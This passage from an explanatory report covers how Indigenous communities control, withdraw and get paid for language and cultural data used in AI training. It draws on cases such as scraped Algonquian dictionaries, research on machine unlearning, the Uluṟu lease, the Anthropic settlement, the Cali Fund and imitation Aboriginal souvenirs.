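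Written terms also fail to stop a developer who disregards them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), a guide produced with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, describes how Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada. Meta scraped the recordings from Faith Comes By Hearing, a provider of audio scripture, apparently against the provider's terms of use, and released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. The guide advises communities to publish terms and install anti-scraping measures, or to consider taking some of their language data off the public web.

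Technical barriers to scraping include logins and limits on how many files one visitor can fetch. In *Response to OIA request* (2026), Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, replies to a request for documents on any barriers that stop automated scraping of Māori knowledge from its websites, and on the staff and funding for them.

Getting material removed later is slow even for powerful owners, and a small language community that finds its stories in a web archive has far fewer lawyers. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives much of the web, and AI developers train on its archive. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Common Crawl agreed to remove the New York Times's articles and confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, but The Atlantic found that both sets of articles were still available. Its director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading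 publishers and said nobody had promised that removal would be "instantaneous or complete".

*A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources*, by Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, two of whom work at Common Crawl, proposes steps that hosts of language data collections could follow when deciding whether to remove data. It uses small languages as its example.

### The data commons of 2026

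A data commons is a shared collection whose members set the rules for access and use. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, an American research centre, are promoting the idea for Indigenous languages. Their New Commons Incubator offers five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, participants get help designing a governance model and writing a funding proposal. Non-Indigenous applicants need a letter of support from a community.

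In *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, The GovLab's Stefaan Verhulst describes the aim as a move "from extraction to stewardship". For now the programme will produce plans, not working archives. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), which reports on a meeting that the three organisers held in New York in September, stresses that the programme is not a binding international framework and notes that a technology company is taking part alongside the communities that are supposed to set the terms. Microsoft's support pays for training that communities might not get otherwise, but a community might reasonably want licensing advice from someone who isn't a possible customer for its data.

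Commons can work without a state or an owner in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had run themselves, some for centuries. Ostrom found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitors who answer to the members, and penalties in proportion to the offence.

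Language data can meet the first of these fairly easily, but monitoring and penalties are harder. Fishers who break the rules have to come back to the water the next day, where others can catch them and shut them out, but a developer that has copied a whole archive has no need to come back. A data commons would therefore do better to let outsiders run their software on its servers than to hand out files. If it can't do that, it needs a steady supply of new recordings that developers want enough to keep the rules.

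| Tool | What binds a user | A scraper who never agreed | Has anyone pursued a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga Licence | A signed agreement | Faces access controls, then copyright law | No known court case |
| Nwulite Obodo and Esethu | A copyright licence; under Esethu, also a contract for companies | Faces copyright law, unless an exception applies | No known case |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Nothing in law | Can ignore them | No legal claim to pursue |
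| Opt-out notices | EU copyright law, except for scientific research; elsewhere mostly courtesy | The same | Publishers have demanded removal, with mixed results |
| Data commons | Whatever contract the members write | Depends on whether the files are public | Too early |

### A demand for deletion in Canada

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project supports twelve online dictionaries, along with verb guides, stories and recordings, for a family of languages spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains. In 2023 two groups of academics asked for its data.

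A team of linguists at a European university was studying how word forms change and wanted to include Algonquian languages because most of their material was Indo-European. They asked whether they could scrape the site and later publish what they collected, then worked out a restrictive agreement with the project. The Indigenous group concerned refused, and the linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out.

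The refusal was partly a response to what the other group, a team of computer scientists working on machine translation, had done. Indigenous organisations and scholars had already told the lead academic that they weren't interested. When students from the team asked for the files, the project told them they needed the language group's permission. Without it, the team copied the dictionary's entire set of trilingual example sentences, which the public site doesn't offer as a collection. They trained models on the sentences and presented the work at a conference in October 2023 as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors happened to be in the audience and found out by luck, as the artists in the carpets case did.

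The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then signed a letter asking the team to delete the data from all repositories, corpora and backups as soon as possible, and to stop calling the work a collaboration. Azin and colleagues cite the demand as an example of the CARE principles in practice, but they don't report whether the team complied, and there seems to be no public record of the outcome. Even full compliance would not have covered the models the team had already trained, because the demand was only about the data.

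Afterwards the project began posting a notice on its sites: "Data-mining and scraping strictly prohibited." An earlier wording would have allowed mining with permission, but the project dropped it because it had nobody to handle the requests.

### Taking material out of a model

When the park at Uluṟu revokes a permit, for example because someone in a picture has died, the withdrawal is complete once the photographer stops selling the picture. Withdrawing a recording from AI takes several separate steps. The community can take it off its own website, a host like Common Crawl can delete it from an archive, and the developer can delete it from the training corpus, but these steps don't change a model already trained on it.

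Retraining from scratch without the material is still the only sure way to remove it from a model. Māori audio made up about 0.2 percent of Whisper's training data, so to remove it OpenAI would have had to retrain the model on the other 99.8 percent. People who had already downloaded the original model would still have it.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to remove material if they plan for removals in advance. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into separate portions, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To remove one item, the developer retrains only the model that used it. However, each model learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

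The amount of retraining saved also depends on how the developer divides the data. Suppose a people withdraws 40 recordings from a corpus divided into ten equal portions. If the recordings were assigned to portions at random, each portion would have about a 1.5 percent chance ($0.9^{40}$) of containing none of them, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. If the developer had kept the recordings together in one portion, it would have to retrain only a tenth.

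A more practical way to handle withdrawal already exists for speech models. Rajab and colleagues trained Meta's multilingual speech model further on isiXhosa by changing only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the rest of the weights alone. If a people's recordings were used only to train an adapter, the developer can fully honour a withdrawal of consent by deleting that adapter. But this works only while the developer has the only copy, and Rajab and colleagues put their adapter online for anyone to use.

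Where retraining costs too much, developers can try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. A common recipe runs training in reverse on the material to forget, while continuing to train normally on a sample of what should stay:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, f_t) - \lambda \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, r_t)$$

As in ordinary training, $w_t$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the step size. Because of the plus sign, the update raises the error on the material to forget, $f_t$. The last term keeps the error down on the material to retain, $r_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that term.

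Experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggest that machine unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. *MUSE* (Weijia Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on language models that had learned from news articles and Harry Potter books. Most made the models less able to repeat the text, but often damaged their general abilities. They also worked poorly for large removals and for several requests in a row, which are the kinds of request communities would make.

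Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on other removed facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that rounding a model's weights, a routine step for running it on smaller computers, can also undo unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to protect general ability, models kept an average of 21 percent of the material they were meant to forget, and 83 percent after rounding to four bits. All of these tests used text, and newer methods may do better.

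Why people want their material out of a model determines whether suppressing its output is enough. Pine reports that communities fear AI tools will impersonate the voices of members who have died. A company that built a synthetic voice from one speaker can delete the model, and one that used a few hours of speech from many speakers can retrain without much expense. With a large model, suppressing the imitation might satisfy a family, provided the company keeps the weights private so that nobody can undo the change. But if people object to a company profiting from recordings it had no right to use, suppression doesn't address their objection, because the recordings still improve the model.

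A contract that covers the model as well as the recordings could require the developer to leave withdrawn recordings out of the next model it trains and to retire the old one by a fixed date. Developers often replace their models anyway, so this would cost much less than retraining immediately.

### Do strict licences starve small languages?

When Okorie and Omino proposed their licence, some advocates of openness objected that it would restrict access to something that ought to be shared. The practical objection is that data under strict terms goes unused, so no tools are built for the language.

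Te Hiku is the strongest evidence against the claim that strict licences deprive a language of technology. NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92 percent accurate on Māori and 82 percent accurate on speech that mixes Māori and English, and Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people have started similar projects. Strict terms can also help bring data into use. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that translated more than 5,000 sentences of the Oshindonga dialect into English but couldn't release them, because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who had made them.

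The objection still has some force. Te Hiku has government funding that most languages lack. The Algonquian project's blanket ban excludes careful researchers as well as careless ones, and the European study went ahead with no Algonquian languages in it. Even the Esethu dataset depended on more open work. Rajab and colleagues had under eight hours of recordings to train on, which would be very little for building a recogniser from scratch. By starting from Meta's free model, they cut the word error rate from 35.6 to 31.0 percent, though the test had only two speakers. Te Hiku rejected building on Whisper in the same way and trained its own model on far more speech, which a language with ten hours of recordings can't do.

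New research may reduce the need for large collections of language data. The Lakota technologist Michael Running Wolf is working on speech recognition that needs less data, according to ICT (2026). He wants learners to be able to practise at home by telling their lights to turn off in Lakota or Diné (Navajo). IVADO's *Making invisible languages exist* (2026) describes how David Adelani, a researcher funded by the Canadian AI consortium, is exploring whether existing dictionaries, grammars and word lists are enough to build tools for endangered languages. If they are, communities will have less need to give up recordings, although a dictionary is easier to copy than an archive of tapes.

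The objection also tends to assume that the tools would be good. Pine's guide warns that companies often demonstrate AI in English, but that for almost every AI technology, it isn't yet technically feasible to match that quality in any Indigenous language. Pine also worries that exaggerated promises draw money away from the community work that keeps people speaking.

Licences that set different terms for different users seem better than either a ban or an open licence. The language's speakers and accredited researchers could use the data freely, and companies would have to ask permission. This would keep most of the promised benefits of openness for small languages. Someone would have to answer the requests, so funders who want more tools for small languages could start by paying for that job.

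### When holding the data works as a gate

Keeping the data lets a community control access, as a park gate does in tourism, only if developers can't get the material elsewhere, as with Te Hiku's recordings of speakers born before 1930. Where the files are stored also matters. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona, Te Hiku's technology chief, advises communities to use paid cloud services or their own machines and to avoid free services like YouTube and SoundCloud. Mahelona also advises against leaving data at universities unless Indigenous people have "the keys" to the database and oversee who gets in.

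A community can also lose control through people it has hired. In 2023 an Indigenous institution paid a web design company to improve the look of a website of oral stories that the institution had built with the Algonquian project. The company copied the audio, text and video from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes and put it on a commercial server whose terms were unclear. The person who signed the contract hadn't known how the original site worked.

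A community can protect new recordings, undigitised tapes and closed archives by holding the data itself. This does less for material that has been public for years, because taking a story off a website now stops only the crawlers that haven't yet visited. It comes too late for the Māori speech used to train Whisper, the religious readings that Meta scraped and the sentences in FLEURS. Communities whose languages have already been used this way can still refuse to supply better recordings that would correct the models' mistakes, but their own speakers would then face those mistakes too.

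## How income is shared in tourism and in data

In April 2026 the Aṉangu owners of Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park and the federal government agreed to raise the owners' share of park revenue from 25 to 50 percent. In *Uluru-Kata Tjuta lease update strengthens joint management and doubles revenue for Anangu*, the Australian Government attributed the rise to current market values and increasing visitor activity. No AI developer seems to pay an Indigenous people on comparable terms.

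### What the Aṉangu earn from the park

The Aṉangu could bargain because the government needs their land to run the park and visitors can't see Uluṟu anywhere else. But the lease lasts until 2084, so the owners couldn't close the park when talks dragged on. They had been negotiating since 2013, according to the Central Land Council's *Anangu traditional owners sign updated Uluru lease*. Brennan (2026), in *Joint management strengthened, revenue doubled for Aṉangu in Uluṟu lease overhaul*, reports that the lease had not changed since the early 1990s. A people whose recordings are already online is in a much weaker position, because the developer has what it needs before talks begin.

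Since 2006 the owners have invested almost A$21 million of park income in 102 projects in communities across the Northern Territory, South Australia and Western Australia. These include a swimming pool with Aṉangu lifeguards in Mutitjulu, the community near Uluṟu, and support for secondary students at boarding school. Kathleen Luckey, who sits on the working group for these projects, wants to put a roof over the basketball court in Imanpa so that people can meet there when it's hot. The Central Land Council expects the new lease to help people with the high cost of living in remote communities.

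The media permits give the Aṉangu a say over pictures, but very little of this money can come from them. At A$20 a day for a permit, raising A$21 million would take 1,050,000 days of photography, or about 144 paying photographers in the park every day for twenty years, even if the owners kept every dollar. Marion Scrymgour, the local member of parliament, said the money for communities comes from park entries.

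For AI training data, a fee for a copy of a recording resembles the photographer's permit, and customers' payments to use the finished model most resemble the entry ticket. A people that sells copies for a fixed fee may therefore be charging for the smaller source of income.

The lease also provides benefits other than cash. The park must reach 50 percent Aṉangu employment, measured in full-time equivalent jobs, by 2030. It must also do more to help Aṉangu businesses win contracts. Parks Australia agreed to recognise the owners' rights in songs, dances, stories and cultural knowledge, and to seek their explicit permission before using them. The owners gained both more money and more control in the same negotiation.

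### Where tourism money goes instead

Tourism researchers use "leakage" to mean visitor spending that leaves the destination, for instance to airlines, outside hotel owners and suppliers of imported food. The Uluṟu lease covers only the park's revenue. It gives the Aṉangu owners no share of what visitors pay for a hotel room or the drone show at the resort next door, although both sell largely because of Uluṟu. The Aṉangu don't own the resort either. Half of the entry fees may therefore be a small part of what visitors spend on the whole trip.

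Tourism income that stays in the area can still end up with a few people. Thompson and Homewood's *Entrepreneurs, Elites, and Exclusion in Maasailand* (2002) examined the land around the Maasai Mara wildlife reserve in Kenya, where Maasai landowners host tourists. Leaders and well-connected entrepreneurs captured much of the tourism income, while poorer households received little. A rule that sends a fixed percentage to "the community" would not have prevented this.

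A project can still benefit a community when most of the income leaks out. Sandbrook's *Putting Leakage in Its Place* (2010) studied mountain gorilla tourism around Bwindi Impenetrable National Park in Uganda. Most of the visitors' spending leaked out of the area, but what remained was worth more than all the area's other sources of revenue combined. A community can judge a project by comparing what it ends up with to what it would have had otherwise.

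Payments for data could leak in similar ways. If a developer pays a language group $100,000 and the group spends $70,000 on lawyers, cloud storage and outside engineers to clean up the audio, only $30,000 stays with the community. More of the fee would stay if local people did the transcription and ran the archive. The Uluṟu lease has an employment target and a commitment on contracts to address this, and a data agreement could copy both fairly easily.

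Capture is probably harder to prevent than leakage. A developer may find it convenient to pay one official or the most prominent speaker, and whoever receives money on a people's behalf may not pass it on. A contract could require the recipient to publish the amount received and how the community spent it, as the Central Land Council does in broad terms for the Aṉangu projects.

### Six ways to pay for data

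A **one-off fee** is the simplest arrangement. The community gets its money immediately and doesn't have to check what the developer earns later, but it gets nothing more if the product does well. The Lakota speakers who signed unrestricted releases for up to $50 an hour accepted this kind of arrangement. A one-off fee seems reasonable for a narrow use, such as testing a speech recogniser on a few hours of audio, but poor for a permanent right to train any model.

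**Payment per work** gives every book, song or recording the same amount. It is easy to calculate, but the parties need a definition of a "work" and a list of owners. An hour-long creation story and a ten-second greeting might count equally. Paying by length instead rewards people for recording more, even if no one wants the extra material.

A **royalty** depends on what the developer earns:

$$P = r \times R \times s$$

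Here $P$ is the payment for a year, $r$ the agreed rate, $R$ the product's revenue and $s$ the share of that revenue that the parties attribute to the community's data. For a synthetic voice built entirely from one people's recordings, $s$ is 1. For a general model, $s$ is very hard to estimate, because each recording's contribution can't be determined from the weights. The parties would have to agree on a substitute measure, such as hours of audio. Royalties also depend on the developer reporting revenue honestly, and they bring in nothing if the developer gives the product away, as OpenAI did with Whisper.

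A **levy** is a charge on a whole company or industry. A fund then divides the money among the people the levy is meant to benefit. Nobody has to trace a particular recording through a model. But somebody must decide how to divide the money, and a company that pays the levy may feel entitled to use everything.

A developer can also pay **in kind**, with computers, training or free use of its tools. Such payment is worth much more to a language group that needs an engineer than to one that needs a new roof. Giving away a finished tool costs a developer almost nothing, so it has a reason to value the gift at the retail price. The Nwulite Obodo licence deals with this by letting the data provider choose what wealthier users give back.

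With **community ownership of the model**, the community keeps whatever the product earns, decides what the product does and can turn customers away. It also pays for the engineers and servers, and bears the loss if the product doesn't sell. Te Hiku Media chose this route with years of government funding. Joint ownership with a developer would spread the cost, but the community would have to make sure its partner couldn't outvote it on how the recordings are used.

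Communities can combine an upfront payment with a royalty. Book publishers often do this by paying an author an advance, which they later deduct from the author's royalties. A language group could ask for the same, with an advance large enough to pay transcribers and a royalty in case the product succeeds. This seems better for most communities than a royalty alone, since many AI products never earn much.

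### Who could claim from the Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, the best-known case of payment per work in AI. Owners claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the list, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, or 6.8 percent of the fund. That leaves about $3,175 per claimed book, before other expenses.

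The $3,000 a book reflects what Anthropic risked at trial, where American law allows damages from $750 to $150,000 a book. It isn't the price of training on a book. The court had already held the training lawful, and Anthropic has told the court that neither of the two pirate libraries at issue was in the training corpus of any model it released commercially. Even so, some press coverage, such as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the payment as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude. An Indigenous people can't use $3,000 as a going rate unless it can threaten comparable damages.

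Anthropic had downloaded roughly seven million copies, and about half a million books qualified for the settlement. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), a book needed one of two standard identification numbers. Its copyright owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions excluded many foreign editions, as well as books registered late or never.

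Suppose an elder told twenty stories to a linguist, who wrote them down and published them with a university press. If the book met the conditions, the linguist and the press would normally have the claim. By default, the author and publisher each got half, except for educational books, where the contract decided the split. The elder would get a share only if she owned part of the copyright or had a right to royalties, and her people would get one only if they owned the copyright.

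Several other groups fell outside in ways that many Indigenous contributors would recognise:

- Authors of pieces in an anthology usually couldn't claim, because the publisher's registration covered only the selection and arrangement of the pieces.
- Translators who had received a single fee couldn't claim, but translators with a right to royalties could.
- Audiobook narrators typically got nothing, even when their names appeared in the search tool for the list.

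The translators' case is the closest to that of a speaker paid by the hour. The translators had accepted one payment years earlier, which meant giving up their share of a settlement that nobody could have foreseen. This is a good reason to include even a small royalty in agreements to record speech.

The settlement also depended on knowing whom to pay. The administrator contacted nearly 595,000 potential claimants and reached owners of 99.5 percent of the listed books, using contact details from more than 170 publishers and from writers' groups. No comparable contact list exists for songs or oral histories. Archives could start one without waiting for a lawsuit by recording the family and community each tape came from, as well as the collector. The court also appointed an official to resolve disputes between claimants over the same book. A fund for cultural material would need such an official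 even more.

Claimants in the Anthropic Copyright Settlement gave up only claims about Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, so they can still sue over what its models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. The settlement's administrators expected to send the first instalment, about 70 percent of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026, more than two years after the lawsuit began.

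### The Cali Fund: a levy that almost nobody pays

The closest existing model for a levy is the Cali Fund, which concerns genetic data. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Indigenous peoples often look after the places where the organisms live. Governments created the fund at the 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, so that companies that profit from the data would contribute money in return.

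Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company should pay 1 percent of its profits or 0.1 percent of its revenue if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The rates are indicative, so governments can still change them. At least half of the money should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, "where appropriate" and subject to national law. The money can go through governments or directly to institutions that the peoples choose.

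The decision lists AI among the technical services that may benefit from sequence data. Under the decision, database operators should consider the CARE principles, but they should also keep the data open. The fund therefore pays people for a use they have no power to refuse. A company that pays into the fund also receives a certificate, which means it is not expected to share any more money from the data that year.

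By October 2026, after 20 months, the fund had collected $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the three contributors: Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000) from Britain, and E-BIOM ($1,085) from Belgium. Two more companies had pledged $3,571. A company exactly at the sales and profit thresholds should pay $50,000 a year by either method, about seven times what the fund had collected.

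The rates are not the cause. IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, estimates that the industries concerned had revenues of more than $1,500 billion in 2024, so 0.1 percent would come to about $1.5 billion a year. The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion. But payment is voluntary, and Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging it or was discussing one. Juliette Landry of IDDRI said that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't.

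IDDRI adds that companies can easily claim not to use the sequence data. AI developers with private corpora could make the same claim about songs or speech. A voluntary levy would then fall mainly on the developers who disclose the most.

Companies have other complaints, some of them fair. They want safeguards on how the fund spends money, and assurance that national authorities will accept its certificates so that companies don't pay twice. Guilherme Cintra of the drug industry's international federation said the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how companies discover medicines. The federation had also gone well beyond asking for clearer certificates and called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale, according to *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026).

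Governments took up the fund again at their next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, where they approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the same rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme further. It would allow payouts before the 2028 conference only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

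The draft also shows how little each people could receive from a global fund. Half the money would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, and a tenth of that half would go to those in developed countries. The Aṉangu, the Māori and every other eligible people in rich countries would share $7.5 million out of $150 million. Among developing countries, the draft would divide 70 percent of the money according to an index of biodiversity. Culture has no accepted index of that kind, and any substitute would be contentious. Counting speakers would favour large peoples, and counting languages would give a language with ten speakers as much as one with five million.

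### An illustrative price for the Māori audio in Whisper

The methods give very different results for the same recordings. Suppose a developer has a data budget of $100 million and annual revenue of $10 billion. These dollar figures are made up, but the amounts of audio are those OpenAI published for Whisper. Its training data included 1,381 hours of Māori out of about 680,000 in total, or 0.2 percent.

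The developer could instead record the same amount of new speech. Each usable hour would cost $500, assuming it takes two hours of a speaker's time at $50 an hour, eight hours of transcription and translation at $40 an hour, and two hours of checking by another fluent speaker at $40 an hour.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data budget | 0.203% of $100 million | About $203,000, once |
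| Recording afresh | 1,381 hours at $500 | About $690,000, once |
| Levy on revenue | 0.1% of $10 billion | $10 million a year, for every rightsholder together |
| The same levy, divided by hours | 0.203% of $10 million | About $20,300 a year for Māori |

A **share of the budget** pays by quantity, at $147 for every hour in the corpus, whatever the language. English would get about $64 million for its transcribed speech alone. But an extra hour helps a small language much more than it helps English. Going by the trend in Whisper's error rates, adding 100 hours to a language that has 400 cuts its errors by about 5 percent, while adding 100 hours to English, which has 438,218, cuts them by less than 0.01 percent. Far more customers use the English version, so an hour of Māori isn't necessarily worth more money, but there is no particular reason to consider an equal price per hour fair.

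The **cost of recording afresh** measures what the developer saves by using existing audio. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost per hour, ranging from $345,000 if that cost is halved to $1.4 million if it is doubled. For ordinary conversation, the estimate is probably close to the most a developer would pay, because it could hire speakers itself for that amount. This limit doesn't apply if speakers refuse to work with the developer, or if the speech can't be recorded again, as with Te Hiku Media's interviews with people born before 1930.

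A **levy** depends on how much the developer earns, and the $10 million looks generous mainly because it is the total for everyone. If it were divided by hours, Māori would need ten years to receive as much as they would from the one-off share of the budget. If the fund reserved half for Indigenous peoples, as the Cali Fund should, and split it equally among the 5,000 cultures that Carroll and colleagues count, each would get $1,000 a year. The base of the levy also matters, because a developer with $10 billion in revenue and no profit would owe nothing under the Cali Fund's alternative rate of 1 percent of profits.

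If each of the 1,381 hours were a separate recording, the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 would put the total at about $4.1 million. That is six times the cost of making new recordings, which makes sense only because the $3,000 was the price of settling a lawsuit, not of buying data.

These methods estimate what a developer might pay for a people's recordings, not what the recordings are worth to that people. The amount depends mostly on what would happen to the developer if it didn't pay. For new recordings, a community could reasonably start from the full cost of making them, so that it doesn't subsidise the developer, and ask for a royalty on top. For material that developers have already scraped, a compulsory levy may be the only way to collect anything, because the community can no longer withhold the material.

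### Does payment turn culture into a commodity?

Some critics object to payment of any amount, an objection tourism researchers have debated for decades. The classic case, in Davydd Greenwood's *Culture by the Pound* (1977), is the Alarde, a parade in the Basque town of Fuenterrabía that commemorates a siege in 1638. The town's authorities decided to hold the parade twice in one day so that more visitors could see it. Within two years, Greenwood wrote, once-eager participants treated it as an obligation to avoid, and the council was considering paying them. The ritual had depended on the townspeople performing it for themselves, and treating it as a show for customers undermined this.

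In a 1989 epilogue, Greenwood qualified this account, noting that the Alarde had taken on new political significance in the struggle over regional rights in Spain. Erik Cohen, in *Authenticity and Commoditization in Tourism* (1988), argued more generally that selling a custom doesn't necessarily destroy its meaning. Performers may find new meanings in it, and a tourist market sometimes keeps alive a craft that was dying out. These cases suggest that the effect of selling a custom depends a good deal on who decides to sell it and whether the performers still want to perform it.

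Nobody has to perform again when a developer copies an old recording for training data, so selling it can't wear out the performers as selling the parade did in Greenwood's account. The risk seems greater for new recordings. If a company pays by the hour, people may record whatever is quickest, and relatives who need the money may pressure elders to take part. The Māori volunteers who read 200,000 phrases for Te Hiku Media did so for their language, and a fee might have changed who came and why.

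The objection also arises outside tourism. Responding to the Yerevan talks, the CBD Alliance, a civil society network, said in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that markets in biodiversity turn living territories into tradeable assets and that "communities' rights cannot be traded away". The alliance did not oppose sharing benefits, but it objected to payment in place of consent. It wanted the scheme for sequence data to include prior informed consent and a real voice for Indigenous peoples in how others use that data.

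Advocates of payment make a strong case that refusing money doesn't keep culture off the market if companies can take it anyway. A developer that trains a paid product on scraped songs has already made them part of something it sells, and the people they came from get none of the income. For material already in commercial models, refusing payment to keep culture off the market mostly helps the companies.

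The reply is weaker for material that a people still controls, and they must remain able to refuse its use. The Aṉangu sell entry to the park but not access to everything in it. They closed the climb to the summit in 2019, although many tourists had come for it, and their share of revenue still doubled seven years later. Under the new lease, Parks Australia may also have to accept their guidance on when to close the park for cultural reasons.

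However, a larger share of the income makes refusal more expensive. If a day's entries bring in A$50,000, closing the park for a day used to cost the owners A$12,500 and now costs them A$25,000. A community with a royalty on a speech model would face the same pressure when deciding whether to withdraw a recording after a death. A fixed minimum payment that doesn't depend on how much material stays in use could reduce that pressure.

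Poverty also puts pressure on consent, because a community that needs a developer's fee to pay for a school or a clinic is less free to refuse than one with public funding for both. Payment for data therefore shouldn't replace money that governments owe their Indigenous citizens, and a people that turns down every offer should still be able to afford an archive. Otherwise, the right to refuse means little to the poorest communities, which often have the fewest remaining speakers.

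## Imitation and misrepresentation, from souvenirs to AI outputs

AI models can portray a people even if it keeps its recordings and designs out of every training corpus, because developers also train on what outsiders have written, drawn and photographed. By controlling its own material, a people can protect particular works, but it can't determine what a picture labelled "Aboriginal" looks like.

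Imitation was a problem in tourism long before AI. The Media Office at Uluṟu checks photographs of the rock, but it has no say over a boomerang that an overseas factory decorates with dots. In Finland, a company could dress its staff in imitation Sámi clothing and stage a "traditional" ceremony in a hotel. The Sámi Parliament opposes such shows in its principles but can't use those principles to stop them.

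### The souvenir market

Australia has the best figures on imitation. In *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visual arts and crafts* (2022), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent advisory body, looked for Indigenous-style products that no Indigenous person had made or licensed. The Commission randomly sampled more than 850 online listings from selected souvenir wholesalers and retailers, and collected some of its data by scraping public websites. It also examined image sites.

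| What the Commission counted | Share with no Indigenous author or licence |
|---|---|
| Online listings of Indigenous-style consumer products | Up to 75% |
| General souvenirs such as keyrings, magnets and coasters | 80–90% |
| International visitors' spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs, 2019–20 | 55–60% |
| Indigenous-style pictures on a major stock image site | Over 80% |
| Designs on a large print-on-demand site | About 60%, including likely copies of Indigenous artists' work |

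The 75 percent is a share of listings, so an item that nobody buys counts as much as a popular one. Buyers spent up to A$54 million on imitations in 2019–20, well over half of spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs.

Buyers can't easily avoid imitation souvenirs. Imitation coasters and magnets cost about the same as authentic ones, and overseas factories make most of both. Most imitations are legal, since consumer law applies only when a seller falsely presents a product as authentic.

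Artists who sold through art centres earned just over A$3,200 each from their art that year, so small losses matter. Desart, which represents art centres in Central Australia, surveyed about 40 percent of the country's remote centres. Ninety percent of those surveyed said imitations hurt them, and most of that group said it was harder to compete with the imitations' lower prices. The centres have an interest in reporting harm, and the Commission did not try to quantify cultural harm. Banduk Marika, one of the artists in the carpets case, described that harm in evidence for a later case against a souvenir company: "Art identifies who you are and how you fit into Indigenous society."

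The figure for stock images matters most for AI. The study came out in December 2022, when image generators had only just reached the public, so people probably made nearly all of those pictures. Crikey reports that Shutterstock, a large stock site, sells images from an AI model trained on its own library. If that library resembles the one the Commission examined, more than four-fifths of the "Aboriginal" images the model was trained on were imitations. Even if every Indigenous artist withdrew their work, the model would still produce Aboriginal-style pictures, though probably worse ones.

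### What the Commission proposed

For designs with identifiable owners, the Commission recommended a new cultural rights law that would let traditional owners sue anyone who used their sacred symbols or distinctive motifs in visual art or craft without permission. If several groups owned a motif, permission from one would be enough, which is looser than the Ganalbingu rule that all owners must agree to mass production. Research, education and personal use would be exempt.

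Under the Commission's proposal, anyone could still use generic designs that can't be traced to a particular group, but if no Indigenous person had made or licensed a product, its seller would have to say so clearly. The Commission rejected a ban, which some artists wanted, partly because a company could hire an Indigenous person in name only and because some Indigenous artists couldn't or wouldn't prove their identity.

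Nearly two years after the study's release, the Australian Government (2024) supported the cultural rights law in principle but only "noted" the disclosure proposal, saying it would consider whether a ban would be better. The Office for the Arts says seven Indigenous experts are now helping to develop the law.

The proposed law would apply to some AI images. A generated picture of the Wandjina, creation spirits painted on rock in the Kimberley region, might infringe the owners' rights, but a generated pattern of dots probably wouldn't. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to hold the person who typed the prompt or the company that runs the model responsible.

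### How image generators depict Indigenous people

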